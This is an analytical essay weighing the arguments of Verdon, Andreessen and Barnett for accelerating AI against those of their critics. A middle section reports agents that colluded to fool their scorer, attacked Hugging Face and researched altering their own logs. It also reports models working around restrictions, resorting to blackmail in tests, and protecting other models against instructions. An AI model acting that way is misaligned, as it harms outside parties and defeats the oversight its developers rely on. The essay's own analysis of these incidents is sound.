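Even if the universe did favour civilisations that use a lot of energy, that would not make the outcome desirable, and the same is true of Land's forecast. Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc follows the "will of the universe". A reader replied with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her death and the nutrients in her body will be useful to younger living things. Nobody would accept that reasoning from a doctor, even if the ecology were correct. *the predictive power of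 dissipative adaptation* adds that someone who falls out of an aeroplane does not get to choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose whether to accelerate, the tendency can't be that strong.

Verdon gave a better argument in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu and two documentary makers. Under the slogan "accelerate or die", he argues that environments change, so anything that stops adapting eventually loses out to things that adapt faster, and that a civilisation without advanced technology might not survive the next large asteroid. He can legitimately move from these facts to the advice to keep developing, because he relies on a goal that most people already have, which is survival.

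Most people who want humanity to survive are thinking of their children and of people like them, while Verdon is thinking of civilisation, or of patterns of information that could move from brains to machines. A reader who shares the first goal has no reason to accept advice that serves only the second. His advice to adapt also doesn't settle how fast to change. A species can die out because it changes too slowly, but a civilisation can also destroy itself with a technology it doesn't yet know how to control.

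Verdon tries to avoid the problem by explaining human values in terms of survival. In the Manifold interview, he calls pleasure and pain a noisy estimate of how likely someone is to persist, and proposes measuring persistence directly. He may well be right about why animals evolved to feel pain, but this does not show that pain matters only as a warning. Doctors give dying patients morphine although it will not save them, and few people think this is a mistake. Verdon also compares critics who find him insufficiently human-centred to the people who yelled at Galileo. But Galileo's opponents were wrong about a fact, the position of the Earth, and caring more about people than about energy is not a factual error.

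### The Kardashev scale

Verdon's preferred measure of progress is the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to sort civilisations into three types by how much power they use. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later made this into a continuous scale:

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10

*P* is power in watts, and each tenfold increase in power adds 0.1 to *K*. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that is 13.3, which gives a *K* of about 0.73. A type I civilisation uses 10¹⁶ watts, 500 times as much. If energy use grew by 3% a year, humanity would reach type I in about 210 years. It would reach type II, at 10²⁶ watts or about a quarter of the sun's output, roughly 990 years from now.

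At the same growth rate, humanity would reach type III, using as much power as a galaxy puts out, in less than 1,800 years. That is impossible, because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across and nobody can spread through it faster than light. Exponential growth therefore has to slow down, even on the most optimistic assumptions.

Growth would also run into a problem on Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If humanity produced 10¹⁶ watts on Earth from nuclear fusion, the heat would come to about 20 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, about five times the initial warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Verdon hopes to move much of the computing into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar-powered satellites around the sun, and a civilisation that wanted to reach type I would probably have to do something similar.

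In the Manifold interview, Verdon advises young people to work out which career would do most to move civilisation up the scale. He left quantum computing for this reason to found Extropic, which designs energy-efficient AI chips. But *K* measures only how much energy people use, not what they achieve with it. Verdon mentions that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Eight billion brains therefore need less than 1% of the power humanity uses, so *K* would barely change if all human thought stopped.

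He partly recognises this, because he also wants more intelligence per watt, and says that his new kind of computing could provide 10,000 times as much. Multiplying energy use by intelligence per watt gives the total intelligence of civilisation, which he calls "the ultimate good". This is a different goal from climbing the scale. If better chips let people do the same computing with less electricity, *K* falls but nothing of value is lost. A commenter on the LessWrong essay compares counting energy use as success to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write.

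### Competing AIs and the danger of central control

Verdon does think AI could be dangerous. In the Manifold interview he says the greatest danger is "a huge gap in capabilities", because a company or country with far better AI than everyone else could predict what the others will do and dominate them. His nightmare is a world government that takes over the leading laboratories, bans everyone else from having AI and uses its own to "engineer consent for anything". He would rather have many AIs of similar strength, controlled by many different people and groups, so that none could overpower the rest. He gives this as his reason for supporting open-source AI and a "Second Amendment for AI", a right to own computing power.

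The case against central control goes back to the founding text, where Jezos and bayeslord argue that regulators have to rely on simple models of a chaotic society and that information gets lost as it travels up a hierarchy. They add that whoever corrupts the top of a hierarchy controls all of it. They also cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. On this view, a regulator who makes everyone do the same thing slows improvement.

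This is a good argument for letting people experiment when failures are small. If a start-up fails, its investors lose money and others learn from the mistake. But a failed experiment with an engineered virus could kill people worldwide. Hsu put this objection to Verdon, suggesting that people worried about AI would accept as much variety as possible as long as the risk of disaster stayed low. Verdon replied that this trade is impossible, because breakthroughs also come from the extremes. Yet societies make such trades all the time. Aviation authorities, for example, ground unsafe aircraft, and aircraft have still improved enormously.

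A balance of power protects only those strong enough to be part of it. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept one another in check partly by dividing Poland among themselves until no Polish state was left. Competing AIs could similarly prevent any one of them from taking over while agreeing on arrangements that leave humans with very little. Verdon wants every person to own a personal AI, which would help if those AIs remained loyal to their owners and were nearly as capable as the strongest ones. Keeping them loyal is the alignment problem, which his critics want to solve before AI development speeds up.

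Verdon is not very worried about the loyalty of present AI systems. In the Manifold interview he says they have little interest in their own survival, since they start up, do some work and shut down again, and he accuses pessimists of imagining them as greedy humans. He concedes that this could change, and his own theory implies that it will, because he says every system acts to maximise its persistence. If that is a law of nature, it should apply to capable AIs too, and people would have good reason to prepare for AIs that try to preserve themselves.

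Verdon warns instead that such preparation makes things worse. He thinks that people who obsess over AI doom bring it about, much as a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might let one escape. Research on dangerous capabilities can backfire, but he tells worried people that doom will become much less likely if they stop thinking about it, which would be bad advice about most dangers. The advice also conflicts with his fatalism. In the same interview, he says that people have no power to stop progress and that "anything that can happen will happen", but also that the world is far more steerable than most people realise.

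In the Manifold interview, recorded around the time of a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government, Verdon says that Anthropic lost control of its own model, which was used for warfare against the company's wishes and became unavailable to its other customers. He treats this as proof that concentrating AI in one laboratory backfires, and says it would not have happened if OpenAI and xAI had had equally strong models. He may be right, but on his account the government overrode Anthropic, and he says in the same interview that he is aligned with this administration and that its AI policy has been good so far. His opposition to regulation has softened a little. He used to favour pure decentralisation, and now accepts that a central authority might set one or two broad parameters, as the Federal Reserve sets an interest rate, though he thinks no regulation is best for now.

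### The objection from a single better replicator

In July 2026 roon, a pseudonymous commentator who has worked at OpenAI, objected that competition might not preserve a balance at all, since one better replicator could take nearly everything. Even a small advantage can be enough. Suppose two groups of AIs begin with equal resources, and one grows by 11% a year while the other grows by 10%. After *t* years the faster group's share is

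1.11ᵗ / (1.11ᵗ + 1.10ᵗ)

The faster group's share is about 71% after 100 years and about 99% after 500. The slower group grows too, and with unlimited resources it would end up far richer than it started. But once resources run short, a group with 1% of them could not restrain one with 99%.

Perunov and colleagues describe the same thing in biology. If two microbes in a flask are nearly identical but one copies itself slightly faster, they expect its descendants to take over. In another example, which favours Verdon, they say it makes no sense to ask whether blue whales or phytoplankton are fitter, because the two live in the same ocean and depend on each other. Which example fits AI depends on whether AIs will specialise or compete for the same chips, electricity and customers. General-purpose systems look more like the microbes, because a model that is better at most tasks can replace its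 rivals in many markets at once.

In the Manifold interview, Verdon replies to such worries by arguing that leaders do not stay ahead, because large organisations tend to exploit what they already do well, and smaller ones that explore new ideas then overtake them. He also says that limits on computation rule out an AI that improves itself overnight. Business history offers plenty of support for his first point, but companies often decline because their managers grow old or cautious, and an AI that could run thousands of experiments on itself might have neither weakness. His second point does not address the example, which requires only a lasting lead of one percentage point, not a sudden leap.

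The problem gets worse over time because selection removes the less fit, which uses up the variety that drives selection under Fisher's theorem. In the example, the variance in growth rates falls by about 96% over the 500 years. New competitors have to keep appearing, and the market alone may not supply them if the leader can buy them or outbid them for chips. People who want many AIs to check one another may therefore need competition law or a guaranteed share of computing power, and both require a government strong enough to enforce them against the leader.

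### Attachment to the human substrate

The "substrate" of a mind is the material it runs on, such as brain cells or silicon. Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular allegiance to biological substrates. They also describe some in the movement, Verdon included, as "post-humanists", who believe that intelligence will have to move to non-biological substrates to reach the stars, and they recommend working directly on technologies that would speed up the move. They compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe, and point out that humans would not exist if earlier species had been able to prevent new branches of the evolutionary tree.

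They also dismiss the worry that humanity's successors might feel nothing, because they think unconscious intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage and lose out to conscious ones. They offer no evidence for this, and neither England's physics nor Fisher's theorem deals with consciousness. An unconscious machine that could do the same work for less energy would have no thermodynamic disadvantage.

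Verdon has kept this outlook in later interviews but has put more emphasis on people. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2024, introduces him with one of his posts: "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." Reason also describes his company's aims as bringing about artificial general intelligence soon and keeping it beyond the control of any single corporation or government. The second aim reflects a concern for human freedom that does not follow from his thermodynamic argument.

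By the 2026 Manifold interview, Verdon was hoping for a "symbiotic outcome". He says that people don't have to leave their brains behind and that biology is "totally underexplored". In the future he describes, some people might use AI to change their genes, others might merge with machines, and fully synthetic minds would exist alongside them. He expects that people who stay as they are would gradually become less fit and die out. He would upload his own mind, but doesn't feel a need to live forever. He also wants to ask how human culture can be made to help machines persist, as well as how machines can serve people.

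In the same conversation he promises longer lives, better health and a higher quality of life for everyone. These promises fit his indifference to substrate as long as helping people is also the best way to capture energy or increase intelligence. That is roughly true today, because AI companies need human engineers and paying customers. Verdon expects trade to keep interests aligned because it turns self-interest into something like altruism. But trade only protects people who have something to sell. Most horses, for example, lost their place in the economy when engines became cheaper, even though they had been useful for thousands of years.

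Two futures that use the same amount of power have the same *K*, even if one is full of healthy people and the other has none. If the empty one used 1% more power, it would rank higher on Verdon's measure. It would also rank higher on total intelligence if its machines were cleverer. Verdon would probably reject this result, since he says that people should avoid causing "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future. But he also says that from the standpoint of physics suffering is "not even an objective thing". If suffering matters anyway, then some of what matters cannot be derived from physics, and the welfare of the people alive now could be a reason to slow down.

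## Marc Andreessen on growth, AI risk and regulatory capture

Andreessen favours much the same policies as Verdon, but he wants them for the sake of people. He helped write Mosaic, the browser that brought the web to a wide public in the 1990s, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June, Andreessen (2023) argued that AI can improve everything people care about and that most fears of it are a moral panic. He said on a podcast that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). In October, he added a general theory of growth in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023).

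### Growth, intelligence and the cost of delay

In the manifesto, Andreessen counts three sources of economic growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He thinks that populations in rich countries are shrinking and that resources run into limits, so only technology can keep growth going indefinitely. Economists mostly agree about the long run. In a standard growth model, output *Y* depends on technology *A*, capital *K* (machines and buildings) and labour *L*:

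*Y* = *A* × *K*ᵅ × *L*¹⁻ᵅ

With α at about a third, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%. The next doubling adds another 26% but takes twice as much new capital, so investment alone eventually stops being worthwhile. Better technology doesn't have these diminishing returns. But the model represents all technologies with a single term, *A*, so it can't show that any particular one should be built as fast as possible. Andreessen's claim that "everything good is downstream of growth" goes well beyond what the economics supports.

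Andreessen also thinks that intelligence improves nearly everything people do. In the essay, he cites research in which smarter people do better at work, stay healthier and live longer. He says AI would spread these advantages by giving every child a tutor, every scientist a collaborator and every leader an adviser. He credits human intelligence with raising living standards about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years. The real rise was enormous, but this figure is far too high for income per person, because someone who began on a dollar a day would now have $10,000 a day, and the average person has less than $100.

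Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who published an annotated copy of the essay, objects that Andreessen lists only the successes of intelligence and leaves out weapons. Andreessen even expects AI to reduce deaths in war by advising commanders, who make terrible decisions under pressure and with little information. Jacobs replies that countries at war often want to kill a lot of people, and that better advice would help them do it. Intelligence helps people get what they want, so whether more of it is good depends partly on what they want.

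Andreessen argues that the public would share in the gains, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create. That is a strong reason to welcome innovation, but the harm from an invention can also fall mostly on the public. An AI company that would bear only a small part of the damage from a disaster has too little reason to spend money on preventing it.

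Andreessen also writes in the manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", and mentions car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. If slowing AI delays cures, people will die as a result, and Barnett has tried to calculate how many. But holding back a drug for testing causes deaths only if the drug works, and it saves lives if the drug turns out to be poisonous. By Andreessen's standard, deaths caused by releasing a dangerous AI system too early would also be a form of murder.

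Andreessen would answer that technology can also repair the damage it causes, since he believes more technology can solve any material problem. Technology has often repaired such damage, but it could not reverse human extinction, so his case for speed depends on showing that AI is very unlikely to cause it.

### Jobs, inequality and speech

Andreessen discusses five feared harms in the essay and accepts only the last, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He thinks people who fear mass unemployment assume there is a fixed amount of work to do. He argues that when machines make goods cheaper, customers have money left over to spend on other things, and new industries hire the workers who lost their jobs. He expects this to continue even if AI could do all existing work. In the manifesto he adds the principle of comparative advantage, under which even someone who is best at everything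 gains by buying most things from others.

Comparative advantage means people could usually find something to trade, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum wage. If an AI can do an hour of someone's work for ten cents, no employer has a reason to pay that person more than ten cents. Andreessen expects prices to fall almost to zero too, which would help people buy what machines can make, but would help less with land. He opposes a universal basic income, which he says would turn people into "zoo animals". He accepts welfare for the vulnerable, but nearly everyone would need it if wages collapsed.

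On inequality, Andreessen argues that greed makes companies sell to as many customers as possible, as happened with cars, radios and phones. That is a good reason to expect most people to use AI, but a weaker guide to who will own the AI companies, because a person can have a cheap phone and no shares in the firm that made it.

Andreessen's argument about speech is stronger. He grants that every platform needs some restrictions, but warns that once there is a system to enforce them, governments and activists keep demanding more. He uses "alignment" to mean this kind of control over what AI may say, and asks whose values it would serve. But someone can oppose speech codes and still work on alignment in the sense researchers use.

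### The argument that AI has no drives

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that billions of years of evolution gave animals the drive to compete and survive, whereas AI did not evolve and is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He concludes that it "doesn't have goals" and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also objects that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis.

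Andreessen is right that nobody should expect a machine to have an animal's fear of death or appetite for power just because it is clever. But *goal* can mean either a felt desire or a result that a system's behaviour reliably works towards. A chess program isn't alive and presumably feels nothing, yet it pursues checkmate and will sacrifice a queen to get it. An AI with goals of the second kind could be dangerous if it were capable enough and people were in its way. Such goals can come from training as well as from evolution.

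Andreessen relies on the second meaning when he writes that an AI tutor will be "infinitely patient" and "infinitely compassionate". Jacobs accuses him of switching between treating AI as a machine with virtues and treating it as only code. Andreessen could reply that he is describing how the tutor will behave, whatever it feels, but then he has to let others describe an AI's goals the same way.

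### AI agents in 2026

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents behaved in ways that are hard to describe without using the word "goal". OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises in which each had to retrieve hidden data to prove it had succeeded, but some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

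METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it fell outside their assigned tasks. Some risked their own scores by running experiments so that others could use the information. Agents also researched how to alter the records of their actions. Some of the details may be wrong, because METR had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and it says these are often unreliable.

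The agents attacked Hugging Face to try to get a passing score, though nobody at OpenAI had asked for or wanted the attack. This counts against Andreessen's claims that AI has no goals, at least in the sense that matters for safety, and that people control it. It isn't evidence that the agents wanted to hurt anyone or to survive. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking exercise, so Andreessen could fairly blame the people who designed it.

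Anthropic's experience supports him in some ways. In October 2026 the company reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. It called the impact minimal. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes other incidents, in which the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access but had connected it to the internet by mistake. One model then attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Human error explains much of this, and the models didn't have to rebel for it to happen, but the company was still attacked.

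Researchers have seen more worrying behaviour in tests designed to provoke it. In 2026, Anthropic described on its alignment blog how models had acted on a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. In earlier tests, leading models had taken harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail and murder. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, which suggests developers can correct at least some of these tendencies once they find them.

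Experiments like these partly meet Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis. Researchers can give an agent a task it cannot complete honestly, tell it which methods are off limits, and count how often it uses them anyway. If more capable models broke the rules less often and showed no sign of hiding violations, the pessimists' case would be weaker. No experiment can test human extinction directly, but the same is true of nuclear war, and few people think fear of nuclear war is unscientific.

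### Whether AI can be so powerful and no special danger

Andreessen thinks AI may well be the "most important – and best – thing" that civilisation has produced. He expects it to become "the control layer for everything in the world", and in the manifesto he looks forward to an "intelligence takeoff". These claims are hard to reconcile with his comparison of AI to a toaster. If AI controlled power stations, banks and armies, even an ordinary mistake could kill a lot of people. His account of history also suggests that humans became so powerful because of their intelligence. People who fear superintelligence start from the same idea and ask what happens when humans are no longer the most intelligent.

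Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver". That breadth makes it more dangerous than a beneficial technology that does one thing, such as vaccines. He accepts that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI too. He proposes enforcing existing laws, since he knows of no harmful use of AI that is not already illegal, and using AI for cyberdefence and protection against biological attacks. This position would be coherent if defenders gained more from AI than attackers. But criminal law mainly deters people who intend to break it, so it would do little about AI agents that attack a company without anyone at their developer wanting them to.

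He has even less patience with caution in general. In the manifesto, he describes a "demoralization campaign" against technology, conducted under names like "existential risk" and "risk management". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) objected that the trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was then showing what happens when people ignore risk management in pursuit of growth. Andreessen's firm had not invested in FTX.

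Andreessen's public position had changed little by June 2026. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a conversation about the economic effects of AI, he warned that many of the biggest barriers to progress were regulation, policy choices and infrastructure. In an interview the same week about common fears of technology, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he predicted that AI would expand human abilities rather than replace them. Both conversations took place before the attack on Hugging Face. In November, his firm's newsletter acknowledged that AI was making software attacks faster and cheaper, according to *Andreessen Horowitz sees AI reviving an earlier era of cyberattacks* (EconoTimes, 2026). That fits the one danger he had always accepted, the misuse of AI by people.

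### Human aims and cosmic aims

Verdon and bayeslord head the list of "patron saints" in the manifesto, and Land appears further down. Andreessen borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the way markets and technology drive each other upwards. Land thinks this machine will discard humanity, but Andreessen writes that it "works for us" and may be "the most pro-human thing there is". He wants a population of 50 billion or more, because he regards people as the source of new ideas, and he hopes they will settle other planets.

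Andreessen's ambitions for energy are as large as Verdon's. He wants everyone to use as much energy as people in rich countries do, and then a thousand times more. An American uses about 10 kilowatts on average, counting industry and transport. A thousand times that for 8 billion people is 8 × 10¹⁶ watts, which would take humanity past type I on the Kardashev scale. Like Verdon, he would have to move most of this energy use into space, because on Earth it would produce about 160 watts of waste heat per square metre, roughly two-thirds of what the planet absorbs from the sun.

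Andreessen can object to overheating the Earth more easily than Verdon can, because he wants energy for what it does for people and would have a reason to stop using more if it made their lives worse. His aims are also closer to what most people want. But they make his position harder to defend if AI turns out to be dangerous. Land could regard the end of humanity as a success for intelligence, and someone who cared only about the Kardashev scale could be indifferent to it. For Andreessen it would be a total failure, so his position depends more than theirs on the argument about drives being right.

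### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explains the demand for AI regulation with the "Bootleggers and Baptists" model, which the economist Bruce Yandle named in 1983. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, devout Christians supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society. Bootleggers made a fortune selling alcohol illegally because the ban had closed down their lawful competitors. Andreessen argues that the Baptists of AI sincerely fear a catastrophe, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want a government-approved cartel that start-ups and open-source developers cannot enter. In his account, these executives shape the rules to suit themselves while the Baptists supply the moral case for regulation.

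Fixed costs make this plausible. If a licence required $5 million a year in testing and legal work, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. A rule that applied only to the largest developers would have the opposite effect, so the outcome depends on how the rule is written.

Andreessen's main example of regulatory capture is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He says that the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger than before. They did grow, but several had bought failing rivals during the crisis, before the law existed, and the law's strictest requirements applied to the largest banks. To show that the law caused the growth, he would need to compare it with how much the banks would have grown without the law.

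For AI, stronger evidence would be drafts or emails in which large laboratories proposed the terms that hurt smaller rivals. The case would also be stronger if those laboratories supported licences but fought rules that would mainly burden them, such as liability for accidents, or if fewer start-ups entered the market after a rule took effect. Andreessen's essay offers no such evidence.

Critics of the industry disagree about its leaders' motives. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, is as suspicious of those motives as Andreessen is, though he is not an accelerationist. He complains that Altman and Amodei stress the existential threat from AI while talking as if someone else should prevent it, which he calls misdirection. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, thinks the insiders who warn of doom are sincere, but he doesn't consider that a reason to believe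 them.

A warning about AI can be right even if the person giving it is insincere or profits from regulation. Companies that make smoke alarms profit when the law requires them, and the alarms still save lives. Andreessen concedes that it is not enough to "impugn their motives" and promises to judge his opponents' arguments on their merits. But he then describes people who worry about AI risk as a cult and suggests that scientists who warn about their own work want credit for its importance. An investor who replied to him in Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* complained that he "resorts to psychoanalyzing those who voice concerns" instead of addressing the issue.

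In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also worries about regulatory capture, but concludes that governments should regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials could take advice from people with no stake in the companies and exempt small developers from the most expensive duties. Andreessen would probably expect the "bootleggers", his term for those who stand to profit from regulation, to win anyway. But he also wants governments to work with companies on AI defences, which would give those companies many chances to seek favours.

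### Andreessen Horowitz's financial interest

Andreessen writes that anyone who takes a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. He earns far more from the success of AI than most researchers do from warning about it. His firm raised more than $15 billion in January 2026 and had expanded its fund for growing companies to $8.5 billion by September, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Andreessen Horowitz Expanded Its Fifth Growth Fund to $8.5 Billion* (2026). *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a separate fund for chips, data centres and robotics. Two companies the firm had invested in, the coding tool Cursor and the model marketplace OpenRouter, found buyers in deals worth over $8 billion to the firm, according to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*.

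Andreessen's investments in AI are a reason to check his factual claims against sources with less to gain, especially his claim that AI poses no threat to human survival. The investments don't prove that he is wrong or insincere. He may have invested in AI because he already believed in it, and he says openly in the essay that his firm backs AI engineers.

Andreessen presents himself as a defender of small companies against large ones. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Mike Masnick of Techdirt finds this stance hollow because Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, which Masnick considers the company most hostile to small competitors. Andreessen therefore has interests in both incumbents and newcomers, though light regulation could suit both.

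Andreessen can also influence the rules. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) notes that he had a seat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology by June 2026. In his model, companies use their access to government to get rules that keep rivals out. They can also use that access to avoid rules that would protect the public, and sincere believers in progress could then be the Baptists.

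## Matthew Barnett on the human cost of delaying AI

Barnett agrees with Andreessen that slowing AI leads to deaths, but he accepts that AI could kill everyone. He wants to speed it up anyway because he thinks a delay would barely reduce that danger, while people would keep dying of diseases that AI could help cure. He, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

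In *Winning the power to lose*, Grace (2025) argued that accelerationists and their critics mostly want the same outcome, so everyone gains if the people in charge are right about the facts. Barnett replied in the comments that the two sides also disagree about values, such as how bad it would be to delay medicines that could have saved their ageing parents. He put the chance that AI will directly cause human extinction within 30 years at about 4%, which is not unusually low. The median answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, were 5% or 10% depending on the wording, though the questions also covered severe and permanent loss of human power.

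### Bostrom's argument for putting safety first

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) is the best-known case against hurrying, though it begins with an argument for speed. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second's delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Someone who wants to maximize the number of happy lives might conclude that technology should advance as fast as possible.

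Bostrom concluded the opposite. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reaching them a few decades late would waste very little of the available time, while extinction would waste all of it. If humanity could have another billion years, each percentage point of extinction risk would mean an average loss of 1% of that time, or 10 million years.

This argument counts people who do not exist yet. Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad only because it harms people who already exist or will exist anyway. People who hold this view have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before better medicine arrives. Barnett reasons similarly, though he also gives the distant future some weight.

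### Whether AI could take humanity's place in the future

Barnett thinks Bostrom's argument suits an asteroid better than it suits AI. An asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth permanently. AIs that killed humanity would presumably survive, and they could build a civilisation and spread through space. Unlike Land and Sutton, Barnett does not recommend that AIs replace humanity, which he calls an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today. But if the future would be full of valuable lives either way, the loss is eight billion lives rather than 10²³, and he can compare it with the lives that faster progress would save.

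The reply depends on AI lives having value. Barnett believes that what matters morally is whether beings get what they want, and that complex AIs able to make long-term plans would count even if their wants seemed bizarre to humans. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered that even on this view, possible futures could differ in value by many orders of magnitude. A galaxy of paperclip makers might have some value, but only a tiny fraction of what the alternatives would have. Such a future could count as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense even though intelligent life had survived.

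Even a small doubt about whether an AI civilisation would be valuable can justify a long delay. Suppose someone is 99% sure that it would be as good as a human one, and thinks that otherwise it would be worthless. Each percentage point of human extinction risk then carries a 0.01-point risk of losing everything, and avoiding that is still worth a delay of 100,000 years on Bostrom's figures. Barnett could answer that the AIs might also do better than humans would. But he would need the two possibilities to balance almost exactly, and nobody knows enough about minds that do not exist yet to be confident that they do.

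Barnett also argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. Few people would accept a terrible war because of its supposed benefits in the distant future, and he thinks they should be just as suspicious of such arguments about AI. He wants evidence that a delay would permanently improve the future rather than postpone an AI takeover. This is a good objection to detailed plans for the far future, but extinction is unusual because its effects do not fade. If a delay prevented extinction, humans would have descendants who would otherwise never have lived.

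### How much safety a year's delay would have to buy

For people alive today, the trade-off is a matter of arithmetic. A delay costs the lives that AI would have saved in the meantime, and it saves lives if it makes extinction less likely. The two are equal when

Δ*p* = *f* × *D* / *N*

where Δ*p* is the reduction in extinction risk, *f* is the share of deaths that AI would prevent, *D* is the number of deaths a year and *N* is the population. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay saves lives only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points.

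Barnett says a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk by ten percentage points. It would save 800 million lives on average and lose 60 million. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut the risk by only one point, which would save 80 million lives and lose 600 million. (He puts the loss at nearly a billion, which is too high at current death rates.) If the risk is 4%, as he believes, even a pause that removed it completely would stop being worthwhile after a little over five years.

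These results depend heavily on how much AI would do for medicine. If it prevented only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would fall to 0.075 points, and a year's pause would need to remove only about a fiftieth of Barnett's 4%. The threshold also falls if the calculation counts years of life, because most of the people who die are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took an average of 40 years from everyone, a reduction of about 0.19 points would be enough. The figure returns to around 0.75 only if AI cures ageing, since the old would then have as many years ahead of them as the young. If all future people count, as in Bostrom's original argument, a reduction of one ten-millionth of a percentage point would justify a year's pause.

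Barnett also expects AI to make people much richer, so they would lose more from a delay. But extra wealth matters less to people the more they already have, while extinction would take everything from them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which the risk of extinction rises as AI increases output, and finds that a strongly risk-averse planner would essentially never choose to build such AI. This weakens Barnett's argument from prosperity more than his argument from medicine.

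In the discussion under Grace's essay, people who accepted roughly the same death rate differed widely on how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Logan Riggs, who counted only living people, would want a reduction of about one percentage point. Michael Dickens objected that this ignores everyone not yet born, and Barnett replied that such people are "merely potential" because their existence depends on present choices. Greenblatt said he would accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.002 percentage points if deaths were the only downside of waiting. Another commenter, habryka, guessed that society would want about 0.01 percentage points.

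Barnett thinks ordinary morality is closer to one point, since societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. Greenblatt pointed out that they spend even less on research into ageing, which by the same reasoning would mean that people hardly mind dying of it. Barnett answered that much ordinary medicine treats the damage ageing does, and Greenblatt partly agreed. But people may also neglect a danger because they don't believe in it, so their spending is a poor guide to what they would choose if they did.

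### What a pause could achieve

Barnett is very sceptical that a year's pause would meaningfully reduce the 4%. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. In his view, AI safety research needs the same feedback from real products, and a pause would cut off that feedback.

Greenblatt proposes a pause that would avoid much of this problem. Developers would wait until AI systems could do all the safety-relevant work themselves, then stop making the systems more capable for two years while the systems did that work. Companies could keep selling existing systems and finding new uses for them. He estimates that the pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about half, or perhaps a third.

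If halving the risk of takeover also halved Barnett's 4% risk of extinction, the pause would save 160 million lives on average, compared with 120 million lost to two years of delay. A reduction of a third would save about 107 million, slightly fewer than the delay would lose. The delay would probably cause fewer deaths than this, because existing AI could keep helping medical researchers during the pause. Some takeovers might also leave people alive, in which case the pause would save fewer lives.

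Someone could therefore share Barnett's concern for the living and his estimate of the risk and still support a pause. He opposes one mainly because he believes waiting would achieve little. The history of aeroplanes is relevant evidence for that belief, but engineers could learn from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people. Greenblatt's estimate is also a guess, since nobody has tried such a pause.

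### Bostrom's later argument for speed

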